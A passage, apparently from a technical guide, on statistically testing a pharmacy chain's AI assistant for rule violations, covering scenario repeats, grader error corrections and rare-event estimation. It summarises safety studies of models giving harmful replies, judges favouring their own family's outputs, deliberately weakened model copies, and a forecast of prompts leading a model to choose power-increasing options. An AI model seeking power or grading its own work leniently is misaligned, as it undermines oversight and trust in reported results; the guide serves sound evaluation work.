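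More seriously, the chain cannot estimate ρ from a test with no violations, because both variances are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A few violations help only a little. Pagel, Prost and colleagues (2011), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, met the same problem in health trials that assigned whole groups of villages or slum districts to a treatment. They simulated births with no clustering and checked how much clustering the usual formulas would report. The estimates were much less reliable for maternal deaths, which they set at 0.3% of births, than for newborn deaths, at 4%. They recommend planning with a range of values for the correlation. They also found that the correlation depends on how common the outcome is, so the chain can't safely use a ρ estimated from unusually provocative scenarios.

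The cautious choice is to assume a ρ of 1 and count each scenario once. Three hundred clean scenarios then give an upper bound of 1%, which holds whatever the true ρ, provided the chain sampled the scenarios fairly. To pass rule B, the chain would need 2,995 scenarios. If it could justify a ρ of 0.5, it would need only 1,648, but it would have to run each one ten times.

### How large the correlation is in practice

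Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. With the more detailed prompt, ρ had a median of 0.74 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.95.

They then calculated the interval an evaluator would get by pooling a model's 495 runs as if they were independent. It was about half the right width for predicting performance on new problems of the same kind, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. It was about twice the right width for the model's long-run score on those 99 problems, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. That interval should be narrower because differences in difficulty add no uncertainty when the problems are fixed. The pharmacy's claims concern future customers, so it needs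 the interval for new scenarios.

Repeating runs can't shrink that interval below √ρ times its single-run width. Unlimited repetition would narrow it by 14% for the median model in the coding study and by 23% for the model with the lowest ρ. The job-search company Indeed published a simple way to calculate such intervals in 2026. The evaluator draws scenarios at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting scores. In simulations with 200 inputs run five times each, it contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time.

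When Indeed replaced the five runs with their most common answer, the interval never contained the true accuracy of a single run. A pharmacy that took a majority vote would make the same mistake, because each customer has only one conversation. If the assistant breaks a rule in 30% of a scenario's runs, a majority vote over three runs will record a violation only 22% of the time. Resampling also fails when a test finds no violations, because every resample will contain none either.

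Coding scores may be a poor guide to violation rates. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and single replies, and most of their problems were either too hard for a given model or easy for it. A pharmacy conversation may contain 12 replies, each with its own random draws, and a reasonably good assistant will rarely break a rule on every run of a scenario. If no scenario has a violation rate above 10%, ρ cannot exceed 0.1, and 300 scenarios run ten times each give at least as much information as 1,579 independent trials. But ten clean runs of each scenario are far too few to show that none has a rate above 10%.

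The available safety data suggest a mixture of stable and unstable scenarios. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The model made the same decision every time for 68% of the requests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each on two other small models. One of them, Gemma 3n E4B, gave unsafe replies in 0.63% of runs, or about 180 replies. These came from only 84 prompts, whereas independent violations would have been spread over nearly 180. Under the beta-binomial model, this implies a ρ of about 0.5 for Gemma and about 0.6 for the other language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Part of this correlation may come from the grader, which agreed with a person on only 80% of a sample of replies and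 could have misjudged the same prompts repeatedly.

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, are less consistent still on some tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, December 2025) reports running most of its agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and calculation, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o at the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 at the easiest. The paper treats a high ρ as a sign of a reliable agent, but in planning a test it means that repeats add little. The paper's calculations still favour adding tasks over repeating them. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running ten tasks 40 times each. But one of the paper's formulas for the standard error treats all runs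 as independent, which contradicts this calculation.

The results in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) seem to favour repeats. Agents attempted four long scientific tasks under 432 configurations of model, time limit and instructions, with five runs of each. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others, and telling configurations apart took about five runs on average. Differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts. That figure is also an intraclass correlation, but it compares configurations on a fixed task, so it does not predict how a pharmacy assistant will vary between scenarios. It does suggest that one run of a long task is weak evidence about that task.

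### Weighing the cost of a scenario against the cost of a run

If scenarios cost nothing to write, running each once would always be best. But someone has to write a realistic customer, check the facts and decide what the follow-up messages should be. Let *c*ₛ be the cost of a scenario and *c*ᵣ the cost of a run. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c_r}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c_r}}$$

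Suppose a scenario costs the pharmacy £2 and a run costs 5p. With a ρ of 0.5, the best number of repeats is √40, or about six. With a ρ of 0.75, it is between three and four. The table shows what £1,000 would buy at a ρ of 0.5.

| Repeats per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | 487 | 487 |
| 3 | 465 | 1,395 | 698 |
| 6 | 434 | 2,604 | 744 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 727 |
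| 50 | 222 | 11,100 | 435 |

The result changes little between three repeats and ten, so the chain does not need to know ρ or the costs precisely. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, mainly to estimate the variances, and then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Such a pilot could work for rule A, which the assistant breaks often enough to measure, but it would probably find no violations of rules B and C.

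If a language model drafts the scenarios for a few pence each, one run of each is close to the best plan, provided the drafts differ in substance. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of models' advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions built from each of its underlying rules. The questions from one rule were so alike that ρ was about 0.9, and the full set of several thousand carried about as much information as 130 independent questions. The 95% margin of error for a typical score was therefore 7.5 percentage points, instead of the 1.2 it would have been if all the questions were independent.

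Different wordings of one situation add more information than exact repeats but less than new situations. Suppose 40% of the variance lies between situations, 30% between wordings of the same situation and 30% between runs of the same wording. A thousand trials are then as precise as about 137 independent ones if they cover 100 situations with one wording each, run ten times. They are as precise as about 217 if they cover 100 situations with ten wordings each, run once, and as 1,000 if every trial uses a new situation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same order on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The best allocation used all the available questions first and then added wordings. Asking each question three times in the same words gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

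### When to repeat a scenario many times

Many repeats are the right choice when the chain wants to find scenarios in which the assistant rarely breaks a rule. If it breaks a rule in 1% of runs of a scenario, five runs have a 5% chance of showing at least one violation, and 150 runs have a 78% chance. When Broadwater and Broadwater went from five runs per prompt to 150, Qwen's rate of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that had produced at least one rose from 771 to 1,554. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most probable wording, but to 74% of them at least once in the 10,000 replies.

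A report must therefore state whether it counts scenarios or runs. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its 2023 model, Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful result. It did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience.

The chain can reserve the 150 repeats for the clean scenarios most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a small program on the five-run results to predict which clean prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked most likely to fail contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Ranking prompts by similarity to those that had already failed worked almost as well. If the scenario about Maya's career history produces a violation, the chain should therefore run similar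 scenarios, such as those about her family and her lunch break, many more times.

Repeats are also efficient when the chain compares two versions on the same scenarios (the comparison itself needs a separate method). Because the scenarios are fixed, the remaining variance is σ_w²/(*NR*), which falls towards zero as repeats increase. The result applies only to those scenarios, so a version that does better on 300 scenarios could still do worse in conversations they don't cover.

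### Building the set

A good set of scenarios starts from the operational profile. The chain divides its conversations into groups (strata), such as prescriptions or shop orders, and samples scenarios from each. As before, the overall violation rate is the average of the strata's rates, weighted by each stratum's share of real conversations, *W*ₕ.

The simplest plan gives each stratum trials in proportion to *W*ₕ. Neyman allocation, a standard method from survey sampling, makes the number of trials proportional to *W*ₕσₕ, where σₕ is the standard deviation of single-trial results in that stratum. The next table applies both methods to 3,000 independent trials, using the hypothetical violation rates given earlier for an ordinary month.

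| Stratum | Share of conversations | Violation rate | Trials in proportion | Trials by Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and orders | 70% | 0.01% | 2,100 | 769 |
| Over-the-counter advice | 20% | 0.1% | 600 | 694 |
| Prescriptions | 10% | 2% | 300 | 1,537 |

Neyman allocation reduces the standard error of the overall rate to 0.050 percentage points, from 0.086 with proportional sampling. Proportional sampling would need about 9,000 trials to match that. Leaving out the weights under Neyman allocation would raise the estimate from 0.23% to about 1.05%.

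In practice the chain does not know the σₕ. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes estimating them from a first round of trials and using the estimates to allocate the rest. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that a small first round can make this less efficient than equal allocation. The danger is greater for rare violations, because a stratum with no violations in the first round has an estimated σₕ of zero and would receive no further trials. The chain should set a minimum number of trials for every stratum and use the pharmacists' judgement, rather than chance results from the first round, to decide which strata get more.

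Wordings should come from real messages where possible, with names removed and spelling mistakes kept. Other languages need their own scenarios. A Polish translation of an English scenario tests whether the assistant follows the rule in Polish, but it adds little information about the situations Polish-speaking customers bring. The chain should group the translation with the English original when it calculates the interval. A language used in 5% of conversations would get only 15 trials in a proportional set of 300. To apply rule A's limit to those customers separately, the chain needs 149 clean trials in that language.

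Conversation lengths should also match the logs. In the earlier example of a risk that rises with each reply, 7.5% of twelve-message conversations contained a violation. If 80% of conversations have four customer messages, 15% have eight and 5% have twelve, the overall violation rate is 1.7%, but testing only four-message conversations would give 1.0%.

Testing every combination of situation, language and length creates too many groups. Twenty situations, four languages and three lengths make 240 combinations, so a set of 3,000 trials has only about 12 for each. The chain can instead draw each scenario's situation, language and length together at random from the logs, so that common combinations appear often and rare ones occasionally. It then needs a minimum number of trials only for groups about which it makes a separate claim.

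Extra trials for the severe rules can weaken the evidence about the overall rate, even when the weights are correct. If all 3,000 trials under Neyman allocation show no violations, any undetected violations could all be in shops and orders, which had only 769 trials but make up 70% of conversations. The upper bound on the overall rate is then 0.27%, compared with 0.10% for a proportional sample. The pharmacy should therefore keep a core set in proportion to the operational profile and use only that set for claims about all conversations. The extra prescription scenarios and any repeats of suspicious-looking scenarios belong in a separate set for rule C, which the pharmacy can expand without changing the overall estimate.

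## Allowing for errors in grading

The trial numbers so far are based on a grader that never makes a mistake. The chain needs to know how often its grader misses violations, which can let a bad assistant pass, and how often it flags good conversations, which can make a good assistant fail.

### A grader for each rule

A program that searches for patterns costs little to run and is consistent, but it misses a dose that the assistant confirms with just "Yes". Pharmacists can recognise a dose however the assistant words it, but they would need about 1,000 hours to grade the 29,956 conversations for rule C at two minutes each. A model can grade them all against a written definition, but its mistakes tend to be systematic, so running more trials does not average them out. Models also disagree with each other about impressions. Those that scored personas in *ContextEcho* had a κ of only 0.42, where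 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

For rule C, the chain can run both a program and a model and send a pharmacist every conversation that either one flags. For rule B, it can give a model the two lists of disclosures and human claims and have a person read the conversations the model flags. For rule A, a model can look for the forbidden behaviours, but people have to decide what counts as mocking or hurrying a customer.

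### Missed violations and false alarms

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of violations that the grader catches. Specificity (Sp) is the share of good conversations that it passes. If the true violation rate is *p*, the grader flags a share *q* of all trials:

$$q = \text{Se}\cdot p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

Suppose the grader for rule B catches 80% of violations and never raises a false alarm. If the assistant is at the 0.1% limit, the grader will flag 0.08% of trials, so the chain needs 3,744 clean trials instead of 2,995. If the grader catches 50% of violations, the chain needs 5,990.

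A test that allows no flags is especially sensitive to false alarms. If the grader wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, such a test with 2,995 trials blocks a perfect assistant 95% of the time. If the grader instead judges each reply separately, with the same error rate per reply, it wrongly flags 1.2% of good 12-reply conversations.

The remedy is for a person to review every flagged conversation and count only the confirmed violations. In the example, the reviewer reads about three conversations, and the perfect assistant then passes. Reviewers must apply the frozen definition, because a reviewer who expects false alarms may dismiss a real violation. If the reviewer confirms only 95% of the violations that the grader catches, the combined sensitivity of grader and reviewer falls from 80% to 76%.

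Reviewing flags doesn't catch missed violations, because nobody reads the conversations the grader passed, so the chain still needs 3,744 trials. Reading a sample of the passed conversations is of limited help. Even if 1,000 of them contained no violation, the rate could still be 0.3%, three times the limit. A second grader can help more. If two graders each miss 20% of violations independently, together they miss only 4%, and rule C needs about 31,200 clean trials instead of 37,400. The saving shrinks if both graders miss the same replies, such as the bare "Yes".

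### How many examples people must label

The chain has to estimate the grader's sensitivity from conversations that people have already labelled as violations. If the grader catches 40 out of 50, its true sensitivity could still be well below 80%. To allow for this, the chain can split its permitted 5% error equally between the estimate of sensitivity and the test itself. The lower bound on sensitivity is then 66%, and rule B needs about 5,560 clean trials. If the grader catches 160 out of 200, rule B needs about 5,000.

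A random sample would contain too few violations for this. At a rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 50,000 conversations to find 50. If the sample contained no violations, a grader that passes everything would look perfect, because it would agree with every human label. The chain can collect violations from complaints, from earlier versions of the assistant, and from runs with a deliberately weakened prompt. It should be wary of examples that staff invent, which may be too obvious, since "I am a human pharmacist" is much easier to catch than "I've got little ones at home too".

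The labelled set must also be separate from the examples used to improve the grader's instructions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compares adjusting a grader on the same labels used to measure its accuracy to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives the desired result. Even reading the grader's disagreements with the labels and then editing its prompt makes it look more accurate than it is.

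### The Rogan–Gladen correction

For rule A, where violations are more common, the chain may prefer to correct the flag rate. Rearranging the earlier equation gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Suppose a model flags 600 of 10,000 conversations, or 6%, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75, or 1.33%. The raw rate is three times the 2% limit, but the corrected rate is below it because most of the flags are false alarms.

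Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes uncertainty about the grader. Apart from a small-sample adjustment, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_g}+p^2\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_v}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of trials, and *m*_g and *m*_v are the numbers of good conversations and violations that people labelled. The table applies it to the example, with 100 labelled violations.

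| Good conversations labelled | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Specificity and sensitivity known exactly | 1.9% |

People would have to label about 14,000 good conversations to bring the bound down to 2%. If they graded conversations themselves instead of using the model grader, they would need about 1,300. Reading the 600 flagged conversations is better still. About 107 would be real violations, and if the grader had caught 80 of the 100 labelled violations, the upper bound would be about 1.8%.

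The correction works best when violations and good replies are both common. Lee and colleagues derive when it beats using the same number of human labels to grade replies directly. For a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 98% when the violation rate is 2%, and 99.9% when it is 0.1%. They tested seven models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

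In 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true scores, with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues' corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw scores almost never did. On Chatbot Arena data, the corrected intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. The test converts the limit into a flag rate, here 5% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty. With 200 good conversations and 100 violations labelled, the pharmacy's assistant could pass only if the grader flagged less than 4.0% of trials. The grader would flag 5% of a perfect assistant's trials on average, so almost no assistant could pass. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the test kept the rate of wrong passes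 near the intended 5%. When the grader was accurate, the test also passed good models more often than a test using only human labels. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximations may be imprecise for rare failures, which is another reason to count confirmed violations for rules B and C.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The model grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the chain subtracts the average difference between the two:

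$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = \hat q - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here *Y*ⱼ is 1 if people call conversation *j* a violation and 0 otherwise, *Ŷ*ⱼ is the model's verdict, and *m* is the number of conversations people graded. Suppose the model flags 6% of all conversations. In a random sample of 500 that people also graded, the model flags 6.2% and people flag 1.4%, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. The estimated violation rate is then 6% − 4.8% = 1.2%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's verdicts less weight when they match people's verdicts poorly, so a bad grader adds little noise.

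Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this estimate has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and found the same in simulations. However, the estimate requires the human-graded sample to have the same mix as the test. When Lee and colleagues varied the mix, prediction-powered estimates became biased, but their own did not as long as the judge's error rates stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs a random sample, so Rogan–Gladen is the better fit for a set enriched with violations.

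Arawjo gives a way to judge whether the model is worth using. If ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and people's, *m* human labels out of *N* conversations are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1-\rho^2(1-m/N)}$$

For the pharmacy's grader, ρ² is about 0.13, so combining its grades with 500 human labels gives only about as much precision as 570 human labels alone. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of good conversations instead of 5%, the combination would be equivalent to about 1,030 human labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels for each version tested, though 30 random conversations would probably contain no violations of the pharmacy's rules.

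The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people, because the judge can agree with them on most replies and still favour one version's style. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no grading, a biased judge with a κ of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement, led to false findings of a difference in about 37% of tests.

For the same reason, the chain should not assume that a grader validated on one version of the assistant will be as accurate on the next. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of labels for both models widened that gap to 33 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma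 ahead, but by 14.9 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and no formula could fully make up for that.

### Graders from the same family

A model may be lenient towards text like its own. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models check yes-or-no criteria that a program could also verify, so the right verdicts were known. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, yet it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed work as that of unrelated models. Other judges showed much less bias, and some showed none. The bias also extended to other models from the judge's developer. In medical chats, it was worse for criteria that penalise a reply for containing something, as most of the pharmacy's rules do.

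*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency when eight newer models ranked their own and each other's answers to 620 questions from doctors. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names did not prevent this, and revealing them slightly reduced it, so the models were probably responding to style.

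The pharmacy should therefore choose a grader from a different developer than the assistant's. If it later moves the assistant to a model from the grader's family, the measured violation rate may fall only because the grader misses more violations. A panel of models from several families reduces this bias, but Pombal and colleagues found that some remains.

### When the grader's version changes

Suppliers replace grading models too, and a newer one is not reliably stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that score essays. Agreement with human markers clearly improved after two updates and clearly worsened after two others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) likewise found no consistent improvement in models that judge search results.

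Zhang and Yang (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that after an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave 93% of research proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. Adjusting the average score could not restore the distinctions between proposals. They recommend auditing about 200 gradings before using a new judge to score anything important.

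The chain should keep the grader on one version where the supplier allows it, and keep a set of labelled conversations for regrading. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such an anchor set to tell a changed grader from a changed product. The conversations and human labels never change, so if the grader's scores on them shift, the grader must have changed. Li's method detected one real version change in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. The common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

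If the anchor scores shift, the chain should measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity again, and regrade the old version's transcripts before comparing them with the new version's. It should report the grader's exact version and instructions, along with the counts used to calculate both measures.

### When people disagree

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disputes, which is reasonable for most of rule C but doubtful for rule A. Suppose two employees grade the same 1,000 conversations for tone. Both mark the same ten as violations, and one of them marks another 15. They agree on 98.5% of conversations, but κ is only 0.57, and their violation rates of 1% and 2.5% fall on either side of the limit. A model trained or instructed to match one of them will apply that person's standard.

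A third person can settle each dispute, but the chain should also report the rate under both the stricter and the more lenient reading. If the assistant passes under both, the disagreement does not affect the decision. If it passes only under the lenient one, more trials will not help. The chain must then define a warm and careful reply more clearly and grade fresh conversations under that definition.

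## Violations too rare to count

Supporting Rule C's limit takes about 300,000 clean trials, or 29,956 if the chain tests only conversations that mention a listed drug. Running the smaller number costs about £1,500 at 5p per trial. Because the intraclass correlation is unknown, the chain should count each scenario only once, so it also needs 29,956 different scenarios, which cost about £60,000 at £2 each.

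### What testing alone can establish

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. They assumed that every input has the same small chance of causing a failure and that the tester sees only the outputs. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that reliability at this level cannot be measured by testing.

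Fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs and calculated that finding just the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second per input, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The pharmacy assistant is closer to this exception than to an aircraft, because the chain can run many conversations at once. Two violations a month is also about one every 365 hours, which they would class as "low reliability". Testing rule C is therefore demanding but possible.

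Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, that the tests represent real use, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. After a period *t*₀ without a failure, the chance of getting through a further period *t* is

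$$\Pr(\text{no failure in } t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A clean run of trials therefore gives an even chance that the same number of real conversations will also be clean. For 30,000 clean prescription trials, that means the next six weeks or so of real prescription conversations. For a 95% chance of one clean month, the chain would need 380,000 clean trials.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether other evidence could make up the difference. A good record helps only a little. If ten earlier products from the same developers all met their targets, the observer, again starting with no opinion, would give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. Stronger prior beliefs would help more, but they would need their own evidence. They conclude that even all the available kinds of evidence combined fall well short of what the most critical systems need.

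In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, though many readers had understood them that way. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Cheap computing had made very large tests possible by then, so they worried more about whether the test software and the judge of its outputs could be trusted. After 30,000 clean trials, the pharmacy should likewise worry more about violations its grader has missed than about the sample size.

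### Sampling from a copy that fails more often

Rare violations are hard to measure even for a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on the 313 harmful requests mentioned earlier and needed more than three million replies per model.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model answers once, with its most probable wording | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
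|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to false alarms. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of the requests, even if every reply were safe. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the real grader raised false alarms less often than that, but some of the rare failures may still be grading errors.

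Importance sampling estimates such small probabilities with fewer replies. The tester makes an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, samples replies from the copy, and gives each one a weight to correct for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model writes reply *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the copy writes it, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* replies is

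$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy assistant, "So that's 40 milligrams?" The assistant states a dose in 2 replies out of 100,000 and confirms one with "Yes" in 8 out of 100,000, so its violation rate for this question is 1 in 10,000. The altered copy states a dose in 4% of replies and confirms one in 16%. Both kinds of violation are 2,000 times as common in the copy, so each violation gets a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. A sample of 1,000 replies from the copy will contain about 200 violations, and the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 replies from the original, the chain would see no violations 90% of the time. It would need about 2.5 million replies to match the weighted estimate's precision.

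Real copies save fewer samples because the weights vary from reply to reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if the copy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, it makes the whole reply 131 times as likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

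The method fails when the copy rarely goes wrong in one of the ways the original does. Suppose the altered copy states a dose in 20% of replies but confirms one with "Yes" in only 1 in 100,000. In 99% of tests, the 1,000 replies will contain no such "Yes", and the estimate will be about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining 1%, a single "Yes" with a weight of 8 will push the estimate to about 80 times the true rate, so the estimates are correct only when averaged over many tests.

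Testers may not notice this error. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the usual check, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, can give a good score even when the sample has missed a whole type of failure. In the pharmacy example, all the weights in the typical sample are equal, so the check would give a perfect score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a related problem with importance sampling over inputs instead of replies. For the rarest targets, the search often finds no input that triggers the behaviour, so the estimate is zero.

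Building the copy used in *Estimating Tail Risks* also requires examples of the violation, which may be too rare to find. Yang and colleagues trained their copies without such examples. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training is counted. However, their largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were as simple as a given token appearing in a short text. The researchers chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities separately.

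*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) retested the method from *Estimating Tail Risks* on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples. The older method's estimates were wrong by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm. The largest error was for the rarest behaviour, which had a probability of 0.25%, still 25 times rule C's limit for prescription conversations. The paper's own method had errors of 14% to 26%. It samples only from the original model, but pauses partway through the replies to copy those that seem likely to end in a violation and drop some of the others. It then reweights the replies to keep the total probability the same.

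Liu and colleagues' method also stays more accurate when the definition of a violation changes. When they widened the definition and reused samples from a very small story-writing model, the older method's error rose from 3% to 58%, while the error of the best versions of their own method stayed within about 2%. If the pharmacy decided after a test to count tablet strengths as doses, samples from a copy altered to produce only the original violations could be badly misleading.

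None of these methods helps a chain that can only send messages to a rented model. Liu and colleagues' method requires the model's internal activations, and the other two require its weights to make the copy. The chain could make its own altered version by weakening the system prompt, but the formula would still require the probability of each reply under the real prompt. The supplier would have to return the real configuration's token probabilities for text generated under the weakened prompt. If the model reasons before it answers, the calculation must also include the reasoning, which the supplier may not reveal.

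### Forecasting from the worst scenarios

A precise estimate for one wording of a request is weak evidence about other wordings. *Estimating Tail Risks* had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. One request had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply from Phi-4, but one rewording of it had a 19% chance. A tester therefore needs to know how likely a harmful reply is for the worst wording that real users will send.

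Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from a much smaller test. They estimate each query's own probability of getting a bad reply and rank the queries by it. They then apply extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the worst to expect among *n* queries. If the tail of the distribution has the shape they assume, then

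$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend to larger values of *n*. Suppose the line gives a probability of 0.01% for the worst query in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. These are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Each further tenfold increase in *n* shrinks the remaining exponent by a quarter, giving 0.56% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

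Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the average error across the main tests was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large.

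In another experiment, they varied the system prompt instead of the user's query, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They forecast the highest probability that any prompt would lead it to choose a harmful option, such as one that increased its own power. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points. This experiment is closer to the pharmacy's situation, though the questions were multiple choice.

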